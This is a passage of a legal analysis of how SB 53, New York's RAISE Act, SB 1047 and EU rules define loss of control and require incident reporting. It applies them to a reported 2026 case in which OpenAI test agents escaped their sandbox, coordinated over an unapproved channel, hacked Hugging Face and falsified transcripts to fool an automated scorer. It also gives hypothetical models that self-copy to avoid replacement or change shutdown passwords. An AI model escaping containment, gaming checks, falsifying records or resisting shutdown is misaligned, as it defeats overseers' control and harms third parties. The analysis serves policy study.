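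Wiley's version would also be circular, because a company would have to decide whether a model's evasion demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk before it could decide whether the evasion created a catastrophic risk. A company that relied on the alert might omit from its risk assessment any evasion that had not yet produced evidence of greater danger.

Although the definitions match, New York's law differs in two ways that could affect how officials apply them. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations to implement the act, so it could try to explain what evading control means. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable general power. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, so courts should expect arguments about who else contributed.

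### The older term, critical harm

Earlier bills in California and New York used the term "critical harm", which described an event, and other provisions referred to the risk of that event. The current laws use "catastrophic risk" and include the risk in the definition itself, so a company has to consider likelihood, cause, scale and conduct together.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Original RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
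|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Number of events | Could include a series of cyberattacks | No single-incident requirement | A single incident |
| Conduct | Weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes and comparable harms | Weapons and a wide range of crimes | Weapons, cyberattacks, four named crimes and evading control |
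| Where evading or losing control appears | Reportable incidents | Testing procedures and reportable incidents | The definition of catastrophic risk and reportable incidents |

SB 1047 had the most flexible definition. A June 2024 draft, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), counted cyberattack damage across "multiple related incidents". The bill that the legislature passed still covered a series of attacks, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill's catch-all for harms of comparable severity, also noted by the legal blog Inside Global Tech, might have covered the obedient model that poisoned 300 people. SB 53 has no catch-all, so its definition excludes any harm that fits none of its three kinds of conduct, however severe.

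New York's original act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, by contrast counted harm not involving weapons as critical only if a model acted with no meaningful human intervention and in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime could be any penal law offense requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or helping someone else commit one. A human plant operator who ignored orders and recklessly poisoned a town would presumably have committed such a crime, so the water company's model could have come within the act even though this test did not mention control.

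The amended law lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft alongside cyberattacks. In most cases, it now covers a model's reckless conduct only if that conduct fits the evasion clause. The original act required a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the company would test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A vague term like this causes fewer problems in a test plan, where engineers can spell out what they mean, than in a definition that decides whether the law applies.

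The original act set stricter conditions for blaming a developer when another person's actions came between the model and the harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended law replaced these conditions with the phrase "materially contribute", which gives courts much less guidance.

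### Are the thresholds too high?

The best argument for high thresholds is that they confine the law to dangers that are new and very large. California's working group of academics had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to those already posed by older technologies. Courts have long experience with ordinary software failures that interrupt a company's work or injure a few people. SB 53 leaves the laws that apply to such cases in place, so if a model's evasion injures 20 people, they can still sue.

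High thresholds also keep trivial reports away from officials and give companies a definite number to apply. The three trade groups wanted more of this certainty in the whistleblower rules. They complained that what counts as a "specific and substantial danger" was inherently subjective, and asked for a bright line.

The numerical thresholds are clear only once the harm has happened. Before that, a developer has to estimate the worst that an evasive model could plausibly do, and no one can say whether the worst case for a model that can copy itself and break into networks is $900 million in damage or $9 billion. The thresholds therefore exclude few scenarios at the planning stage, but they exclude nearly all actual evasions when officials review them afterward, because most will end with small losses or none.

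This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence. The working group's final report, quoted in a press release from Senator Wiener, found that the evidence behind loss-of-control concerns had grown since its March 2025 draft. That evidence came largely from tests and companies' own reports, not from disasters. Officials may learn more about the next failure from a model that evades its developer and causes $5 million in damage before it is caught than from a forecast, but under the law, no catastrophic risk would have materialized.

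The burden of a lower threshold might also be smaller than it looks. The computing and revenue limits already protect small companies, and Anthropic told legislators in a letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Most of the companies that would have to examine smaller evasions already do so. They would lose some freedom to decide which of those evasions to report to the state.

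The hardest question under the statute is whether a model evaded anyone's control. An incident with 60 deaths would clearly exceed the threshold of 50, but lawyers would still argue about control, because the statute relies on the single word "evade" and does not define it.

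## When loss of control must be reported, and the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of event, called critical safety incidents, to the state. Three involve harm that has already happened, so officials will rarely hear of a near miss. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. California's emergency office said the breach fell below the reporting threshold.

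### The four kinds of incident

The statute, in the full text that AGORA reproduces, lists these:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them, if it leads to a death or a physical injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model", if it kills or physically injures someone.
4. A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the way the model does it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

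New York and Illinois use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the legal research group LawAI.

The third item is the only one that names loss of control, and the law doesn't define the phrase. In most cases the missing definition won't matter, because the item applies only when someone is hurt, and usually nobody will be. One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious, so the bar is far lower than the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. Property damage doesn't count under this item. Suppose a model that runs a warehouse doesn't stop when ordered to. If one of its forklifts breaks a worker's toe, the developer must report the loss of control. If the model instead ruins $900 million worth of stock and hurts nobody, the developer doesn't have to report it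 under the third item, and the loss is too small to count under the second.

Only the fourth item can cover a near miss, and it requires the model to deceive its developer. It doesn't cover a model that announces it will ignore the stop order and then ignores it, because that model deceives nobody. It also doesn't cover a model that lies to a customer in order to keep running, unless the model deceives the developer too, although the evasion clause covers a model that escapes the control of its "developer or user".

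### Deadlines and the contents of a report

A California developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The amended RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also starts the clock earlier, when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reasonable-belief trigger could matter more than the shorter deadline. A company that spends two months working out whether its model deceived it can argue in California that it discovered the incident only at the end of that period, but in New York it would probably have missed the deadline.

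Both states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the rule can fail to apply before anyone is hurt, when a warning would help most. Suppose a model takes over the gates of a dam at noon, without deceiving its developer, and engineers expect a flood by midnight. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the loss of control isn't yet a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty doesn't apply. A court would probably look for a way around this result, and any sensible developer would call the police anyway.

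The state's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still want to know after a breach like the one at Hugging Face: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier signs. A developer could comply fully with either law without answering any of these questions.

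The public would learn even less, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office must publish an anonymized yearly summary from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do the same a year later. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company in Hugging Face's position could itself have told the state. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

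### Near misses in the earlier bills

Earlier versions of both state laws covered more. The vetoed SB 1047 made four kinds of incident reportable, none of which required an injury. It covered unrequested behaviour by a model and the theft or escape of its weights, but also "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and the unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm. The original RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), had almost the same list but counted any unauthorized use of a frontier model.

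| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses that count | Unrequested behaviour, theft or escape of weights, failed controls, some unauthorized use | The same, with any unauthorized use | Deception of the developer | Deception of the developer |
| Required link to a larger danger | Demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 |
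| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Attorney General | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

All four texts contain some link to a larger danger, which excludes trivial events. A chatbot that books the wrong flight has done something its user didn't request, but it hasn't raised the risk of mass casualties. The enacted laws kept this link and also reduced the list of events to one. They don't require a report when a model defeats its developer's controls and shows beyond any doubt that it could cause a catastrophe, as long as it does so without hurting or deceiving anyone.

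One argument for the shorter list is that the terms the legislatures dropped, "critical failure" and "behavior other than at the request of a user", are vague. A company that faces penalties for not reporting may therefore report everything. But the reports are so short that extra ones would take companies little work, and the term the legislatures kept, "deceptive techniques", isn't much clearer.

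### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack. By its account, reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company turned off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox whose only link to the outside was one internal service. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only within the test. According to KTVU's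 *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the agents went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and got online without human direction. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave outsiders much more information on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files through an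 unapproved message board. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that they could not solve, and the agents worked together to make the test's automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had suggested that they were looking for the answers. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but they still joined in.

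The investigation's limits matter for the legal question. It mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise from the investigation. The investigators could therefore describe in great detail what the agents did, but not how readily OpenAI could have stopped them.

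### The three categories that require harm

The incident does not fit the first category, which requires death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena found no physical injury, so the category would not apply even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights.

For the second, the agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped the environment where their developer meant to keep them. But Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, so the breach met neither the damage threshold nor the casualty threshold. A risk of catastrophe materializes when the catastrophe happens, so arguing that this one had partly materialized would stretch the word.

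Under the third category, whether OpenAI lost control of its agents depends on the definition used. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts deviating from rules and subverting oversight as loss of control, so it would probably cover the breach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. It is hard to say whether the breach meets that test, partly because the investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. California never had to choose between these definitions because the third category could not apply without an injury.

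On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was clearly right about these three categories, but whether he was right overall depends on the fourth.

### Did the evaluation exclusion apply?

KQED reported in July that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Mission Local describes the reporting duty as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". If these reports are right, the fourth category can't apply. But Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks and, as far as they knew, had not contemplated an attack on a real company.

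The text of SB 53 supports Arnold and Llerena more strongly than they claim. The law excludes evaluations only in its fourth category, so an injury that a model causes during a test is reportable like any other. Even the fourth category excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI invited the agents in its test to defeat the security of the programs they were given as targets, but not to deceive OpenAI.

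The likely purpose of the exclusion supports the same conclusion. Developers sometimes set traps to see whether a model will lie to them. If every lie in such a test had to be reported, the state would receive many reports of behavior the tests were designed to produce, and companies might run fewer tests. Neither concern applies when a model does something its testers never planned for. Even if OpenAI had been testing for deception, a break-in at an uninvolved company would be hard to describe as part of "the context" of the test.

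KQED's summary also wrongly limits the reporting duty to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, leaving out the deception category.

### Deception, on the July evidence and the August evidence

With the exclusion settled, three questions remain: whether the agents deceived OpenAI, whether they did so to subvert its controls or monitoring, and whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

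When Arnold and Llerena considered the first question in July, they found support for either answer. The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But the agents might simply have used every means they could find, and the public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did.

By late August it was clear that some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions, which is deceptive in any ordinary sense of the word. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such false entries, and at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts.

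It is less clear whom the agents were deceiving. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts was always about the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. Greenblatt writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents cheated on a test and did not deceive their developer.

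This argument is weak. An employee who forges receipts to get past the company's expenses software has deceived the company, even if no manager ever looks at them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, far more than its staff could watch individually, so it had to rely on software to monitor them. If fooling that software didn't count as deceiving the developer, the fourth category would cover very little.

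The second question gives OpenAI a better defence. A scorer decides whether an agent has passed, which is different from restraining or monitoring it. The transcripts are also a record of what the agents did, so false entries could undermine monitoring whatever the reason for them. But the statute covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which could refer to the model's purpose or to the effect. The purpose here was a passing grade, and there was hardly any effect. The false entries were small in scale, and Greenblatt describes the ones he saw as tests that were easy to notice. The agents also altered some activity logs, but the transcripts did not come from these logs.

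The conduct that did subvert OpenAI's controls involved much less deception. The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting a flaw, which can be done without deceiving anyone. Mission Local writes that the agents left each other "secret messages", but the investigators call the message board "unsanctioned", and agents can use an unapproved channel without hiding it. The agents did use stolen credentials against Hugging Face, which is a kind of impersonation. But that deceived Hugging Face, and the statute counts only deception of the developer.

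The fourth category requires one act to both deceive and subvert, but the acts in the breach mostly did only one or the other. Greenblatt mentions one possible exception, in which an agent proposed a malicious code change and gave it a misleading description. If the code belonged to OpenAI and the change would have weakened a safeguard, this act might come closer to meeting the statute's definition than the whole attack on Hugging Face. He doesn't specify in his summary whose code it was.

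Arnold and Llerena thought the third question, about increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest for anyone arguing that the law covered the breach. They reasoned that better hacking skills raise the stakes, but so do most improvements in AI models, and that a breach that cost little and injured nobody is far from a disaster on the scale set by the law. The August findings weaken this reasoning. The agents divided up work, and some accepted failing their own tasks so they could gather information for the rest. Hundreds joined an attack on a real company within hours of learning about it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

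The breach seems to have demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. But the fourth category requires that the model used deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increase. The coordinated attack, not the deception, revealed the danger, and it would have been nearly as alarming if every transcript had been accurate.

On the public evidence, Snow's answer was probably correct for the fourth category too, but the case was much closer than his remark suggests. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, so a judge could decide that falsified transcripts and a broken sandbox were parts of one course of conduct. That would probably be enough to require a report.

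Snow gave his answer 16 days before the investigators published the facts that make this a borderline case. Arnold and Llerena object in particular that the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived its developer and whether the incident signals greater risk, which the developer often can't tell without an investigation. OpenAI held the transcripts throughout, so the state could judge only from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose.

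The emergency office later defended the law's narrow scope. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a weak defense here, though true and adequate for an ordinary theft from OpenAI, because the company's own models carried out the attack and the legislature cited both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control in its findings as reasons for the law. OpenAI doesn't seem to share the office's view, since it has asked California to widen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

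Because the reporting duty did not apply, the public depended on what OpenAI was willing to say and on the investigators it let in. But OpenAI had not disclosed another incident, which SB 53 also did not cover. Mission Local recounts that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text largely supports his view.

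Two of the bill's four triggers fit the breach. The agents attacked Hugging Face without a request from any user, since OpenAI had asked them to solve hacking exercises, not to break into another company. The sandbox's failure also looks like a critical failure of technical controls. The trigger for escaped weights fits less well, because an agent can attack a remote computer without its weights being moved. None of these triggers requires deception or injury.

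In AGORA's copy of the bill, the reporting duty covered "each" safety incident affecting the model, with no exception for testing. Some of the bill's other duties, including the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, did not apply to a model used only for training or reasonable evaluation.

Wiener's claim is weakest on whether the breach added to a larger danger, because SB 1047 required an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". On a strict reading, OpenAI could argue that the breach revealed what the models could already do but did not increase the risk. The original RAISE Act avoided this problem because it required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". If New York had kept that text, which was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, it would have been in force by July 2026, and there would be little doubt that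 it covered the breach.

Even under the strict reading of SB 1047, OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that it did not have to report the breach. During the attack, the agents were connected to the internet and had stolen credentials and access to another company's systems, all of which made serious damage more likely. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally. OpenAI would probably have had to notify the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

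SB 1047 might not have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have let California begin mandatory audits and require companies to do more to guard against such incidents. The bill did require yearly audits, but the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, which an auditor could easily have missed.

An earlier report might have helped more. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month. Under SB 53, OpenAI did not have to report this unless the agents had also deceived it in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, the agents' behaviour would at least have counted as unrequested, and if it demonstrably increased the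 risk of a critical harm, the 72-hour reporting deadline could have passed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Calvin says it is still "an open question" how much OpenAI understood in May.

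## How the EU defines systemic risk and loss of control

California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. EU rules probably did require a report, because they set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The AI Act defines systemic risk, but neither that definition nor the duties that depend on it mention loss of control. The Code of Practice defines loss of control.

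### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and customers that build on a model or use it.

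High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the standard rises as models improve. If cheap, older models can copy themselves onto new servers by 2029, the danger might be greater than it is today, but a provider could argue that it is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

The harm can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so foreseeability matters only for harm that hasn't happened yet. The EU definition therefore avoids SB 53's difficulty with disasters that nobody predicted.

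The value-chain condition is harder to apply to loss of control. A model that escapes from a laboratory before release has no customers, so it would cause damage through the networks it breaks into.

The Act's preamble comes closer to naming loss of control. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international approaches have identified. It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that start a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't impose duties of their own.

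Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page. Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that sets no fixed deadline.

### Appendix 1 of the Code

The Commission appointed nine independent experts, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, to lead the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Their account of systemic risk is in Appendix 1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

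The appendix begins with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A provider must draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. Some of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment could fall under risks to society, though a provider would have to connect that risk to its own model.

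The appendix then describes the characteristics of a systemic risk. The three essential ones repeat Article 3(65). Six others can contribute but aren't required: the risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, compound or cascade, be hard to reverse, or let a few actors or events cause disproportionate damage.

The text describes a "compounding or cascading" risk as one that "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions", which is narrower than the label suggests. A power failure that shuts down a hospital's water supply would be a chain reaction. A thousand small failures may add up without triggering anything, and they would then fall outside the description even though they are compounding.

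The Code treats irreversibility as only a contributing characteristic, so a loss of control can fit its description even if people easily regain control after an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count such a case as loss of control.

Next come 37 possible sources of risk, in three groups:

- Capabilities are what a model can do. They include evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and automating AI research.
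- Propensities are what it tends to do. They include harmful resistance to changes in its goals, "colluding" with other AI models or systems, and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them.
- Affordances and other sources come from a model's configuration and surroundings. They include its access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems.

The appendix therefore mentions interaction between AI systems several times, while the state definitions don't mention it. A provider must consider the sources in the appendix when it looks for risks, but if it finds two of its models colluding in a test, it doesn't have to report this as an incident unless something more happens.

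The appendix ends with the four specified risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control.

### Losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down

The Code uses the term "loss of control" for the risks that arise when humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of these risks, including misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking behaviour.

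"Direct" is the broadest of the three verbs. The coding system that wiped a company's database had not followed directions, even though it was easy to stop.

The state definitions have no counterpart to "modify". Suppose engineers retrain a model to stop deleting old records. The model passes every test, then starts deleting records again once deployed. The engineers can still switch it off, but they can't reliably modify it. A California court would first have to decide whether passing the tests deceptively counts as evading control.

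"Shut down" seems the easiest verb to test on a single copy of a model, because someone can give the order and watch. But stopping one copy may not be enough, because in risk assessment, according to the Code's glossary, "a model" covers all the versions that together create the risk. If a provider publishes a model's weights, nobody can be sure of shutting down every copy, so the definition, read literally, would make every such release a loss of control. The drafters can't have meant this, since they treat public release as a legitimate choice elsewhere in the chapter, but a provider should at least consider that it can't take the model back.

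"Reliably" applies to all three verbs, and the Code sets no numerical threshold for it. A model that stops 999 times out of 1,000 when ordered to may be reliable enough for sorting photographs but not for running a chemical plant.

The "or" is as ambiguous here as it is in SB 53. If people must lose all three abilities, those who can still shut a model down have not lost control of it, even if they can no longer direct it. The better reading is that losing any one ability is enough. One of the Code's recitals says to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, and a model that nobody can direct may cause harm before anyone thinks to shut it down.

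The definition also refers simply to "humans", whereas SB 53 refers to a model's "frontier developer or user". This changes the answer in several cases:

| Case | SB 53's evasion clause | The Code's loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A model keeps running for an hour after a stop order | Covered | Covered |
| The only employee with the shutdown credentials has left | Not covered | Covered |
| A thief runs stolen weights, and the model obeys him | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, because a human still directs it |
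| A customer persuades a model to switch off its developer's monitoring | Depends on the meaning of "or" | Probably not covered, for the same reason |
| A model follows a mistaken instruction and poisons 300 people | Not covered | Not covered |

The main difference is in the second row. SB 53 refers to something a model does, while the Code refers to people losing an ability, so its definition can be met even if the model has done nothing. The last row is less troubling in Europe than in California because signatories to the Code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. They must consider major accidents, among other examples, and the Code lists unreliable performance as a source of systemic risk.

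The Code also treats loss of control as a cause of harm. It refers to risks *from* losing the ability to control a model, and the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A forgotten copy of a model doing arithmetic on a university server would therefore pose little risk unless it could go on to cause harm.

### One provider's assessment

A hypothetical provider has signed the Code and wants to sell a model that maintains its customers' servers. The Code requires the provider to complete a full multi-step assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and to run lighter tests at points it chooses during development. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the multi-step assessment as applying to each major decision, such as a release or a large training run, which is more than the Code's text requires for training.

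The first step is to identify risks. The Code automatically puts all four specified risks, including loss of control, on the provider's list, so a signatory must assess loss of control even if it argues that its model is harmless. In California, a large frontier developer must assess catastrophic risk, but it can decide how much attention to give evasion.

The provider then writes scenarios. In one, a customer schedules an update that will replace the model, and the model copies itself to another customer's server before the update runs. In another, the model changes the passwords that engineers would need to stop it.

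Next, the provider evaluates the model. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended, to catch behaviour that nobody predicted. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do and to reduce the chance that it hides its abilities. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the provider has already shown a similar model to be safe or has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate".

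It must also set risk tiers. For a specified risk, these must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The provider might choose three:

1. The model can copy itself when a tester explains how.
2. It can escape from a standard sandbox without help.
3. It can keep copies running for a week while a skilled team tries to remove them.

In testing, the model reaches the first tier and never escapes from the sandbox in 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true escape rate of almost 3%. At that rate, the model could escape nearly 300 times if customers later give it 10,000 similar opportunities. The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, so the provider treats the model as if it had reached the second tier and adds the safeguards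 planned for that tier.

Finally, the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. If it is, the provider may proceed, but it must send a report justifying the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

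The tiers describe a model's capabilities, while the definition concerns whether people can still control it. Two companies could run the same model, one with a tested way to cut its power and the other with an untested shutdown procedure. The model would be in the same tier at both, although the second company is much closer to losing control. The provider has to account for this difference when it assesses its safeguards.

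### Serious incidents and deadlines

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention loss of control. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of its terms are undefined or vague. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers only the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.

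The Code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

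A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report must explain the chain of events, the root cause, the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. Arnold and Llerena complain that a developer can meet California's requirements without explaining why an incident happened, but this complaint would be much weaker against the EU's requirements.

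The cybersecurity row creates a legal problem because the AI Act's definition has no cybersecurity category. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A provider could therefore argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it also causes one of the Act's four harms, and that the Code merely shortens the deadline for such attacks. But the Code lists cyberattacks and escaped weights without that condition, so a signatory that failed to report one would be taking a considerable risk.

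The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. But if a near miss materially undermines a signatory's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the signatory must update its report on the model and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The AI Office may therefore learn about some failures that SB 53 would not require developers to report to California.

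### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and attacked another company, though no one had instructed them to do either. People had failed to direct them reliably, so the breach fits the Code's definition of loss of control if losing just one of the three abilities is enough.

The Hugging Face incident also looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. It is less clear whether it meets the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that its customers' other models and datasets were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Serious harm to property would therefore be hard to show, though a breach of data protection law might qualify if the agents reached personal data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI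 Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI probably informed the Commission in time. According to The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had both told them before the incidents became public. If the officials meant before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, OpenAI missed the five-day deadline only if it knew of its models' role before 16 July. It is not public whether OpenAI's first notice contained everything the Code requires.

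It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties begin only once a model is on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for the breach was never released.

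There are several ways around this exemption, of varying strength:

- The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data outside the laboratory. An accidental escape is neither.
- Internal use can sometimes count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it isn't available for models with systemic risk. This could matter for a company that uses an unreleased model to write its software. It helps less with a hacking test, since the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its intended purpose, and own use counts only within the EU.
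- Article 55 covers risks from "development". That wording supports a duty to assess how a provider develops its model, but it doesn't clearly extend the duty to a model that never reaches the market.

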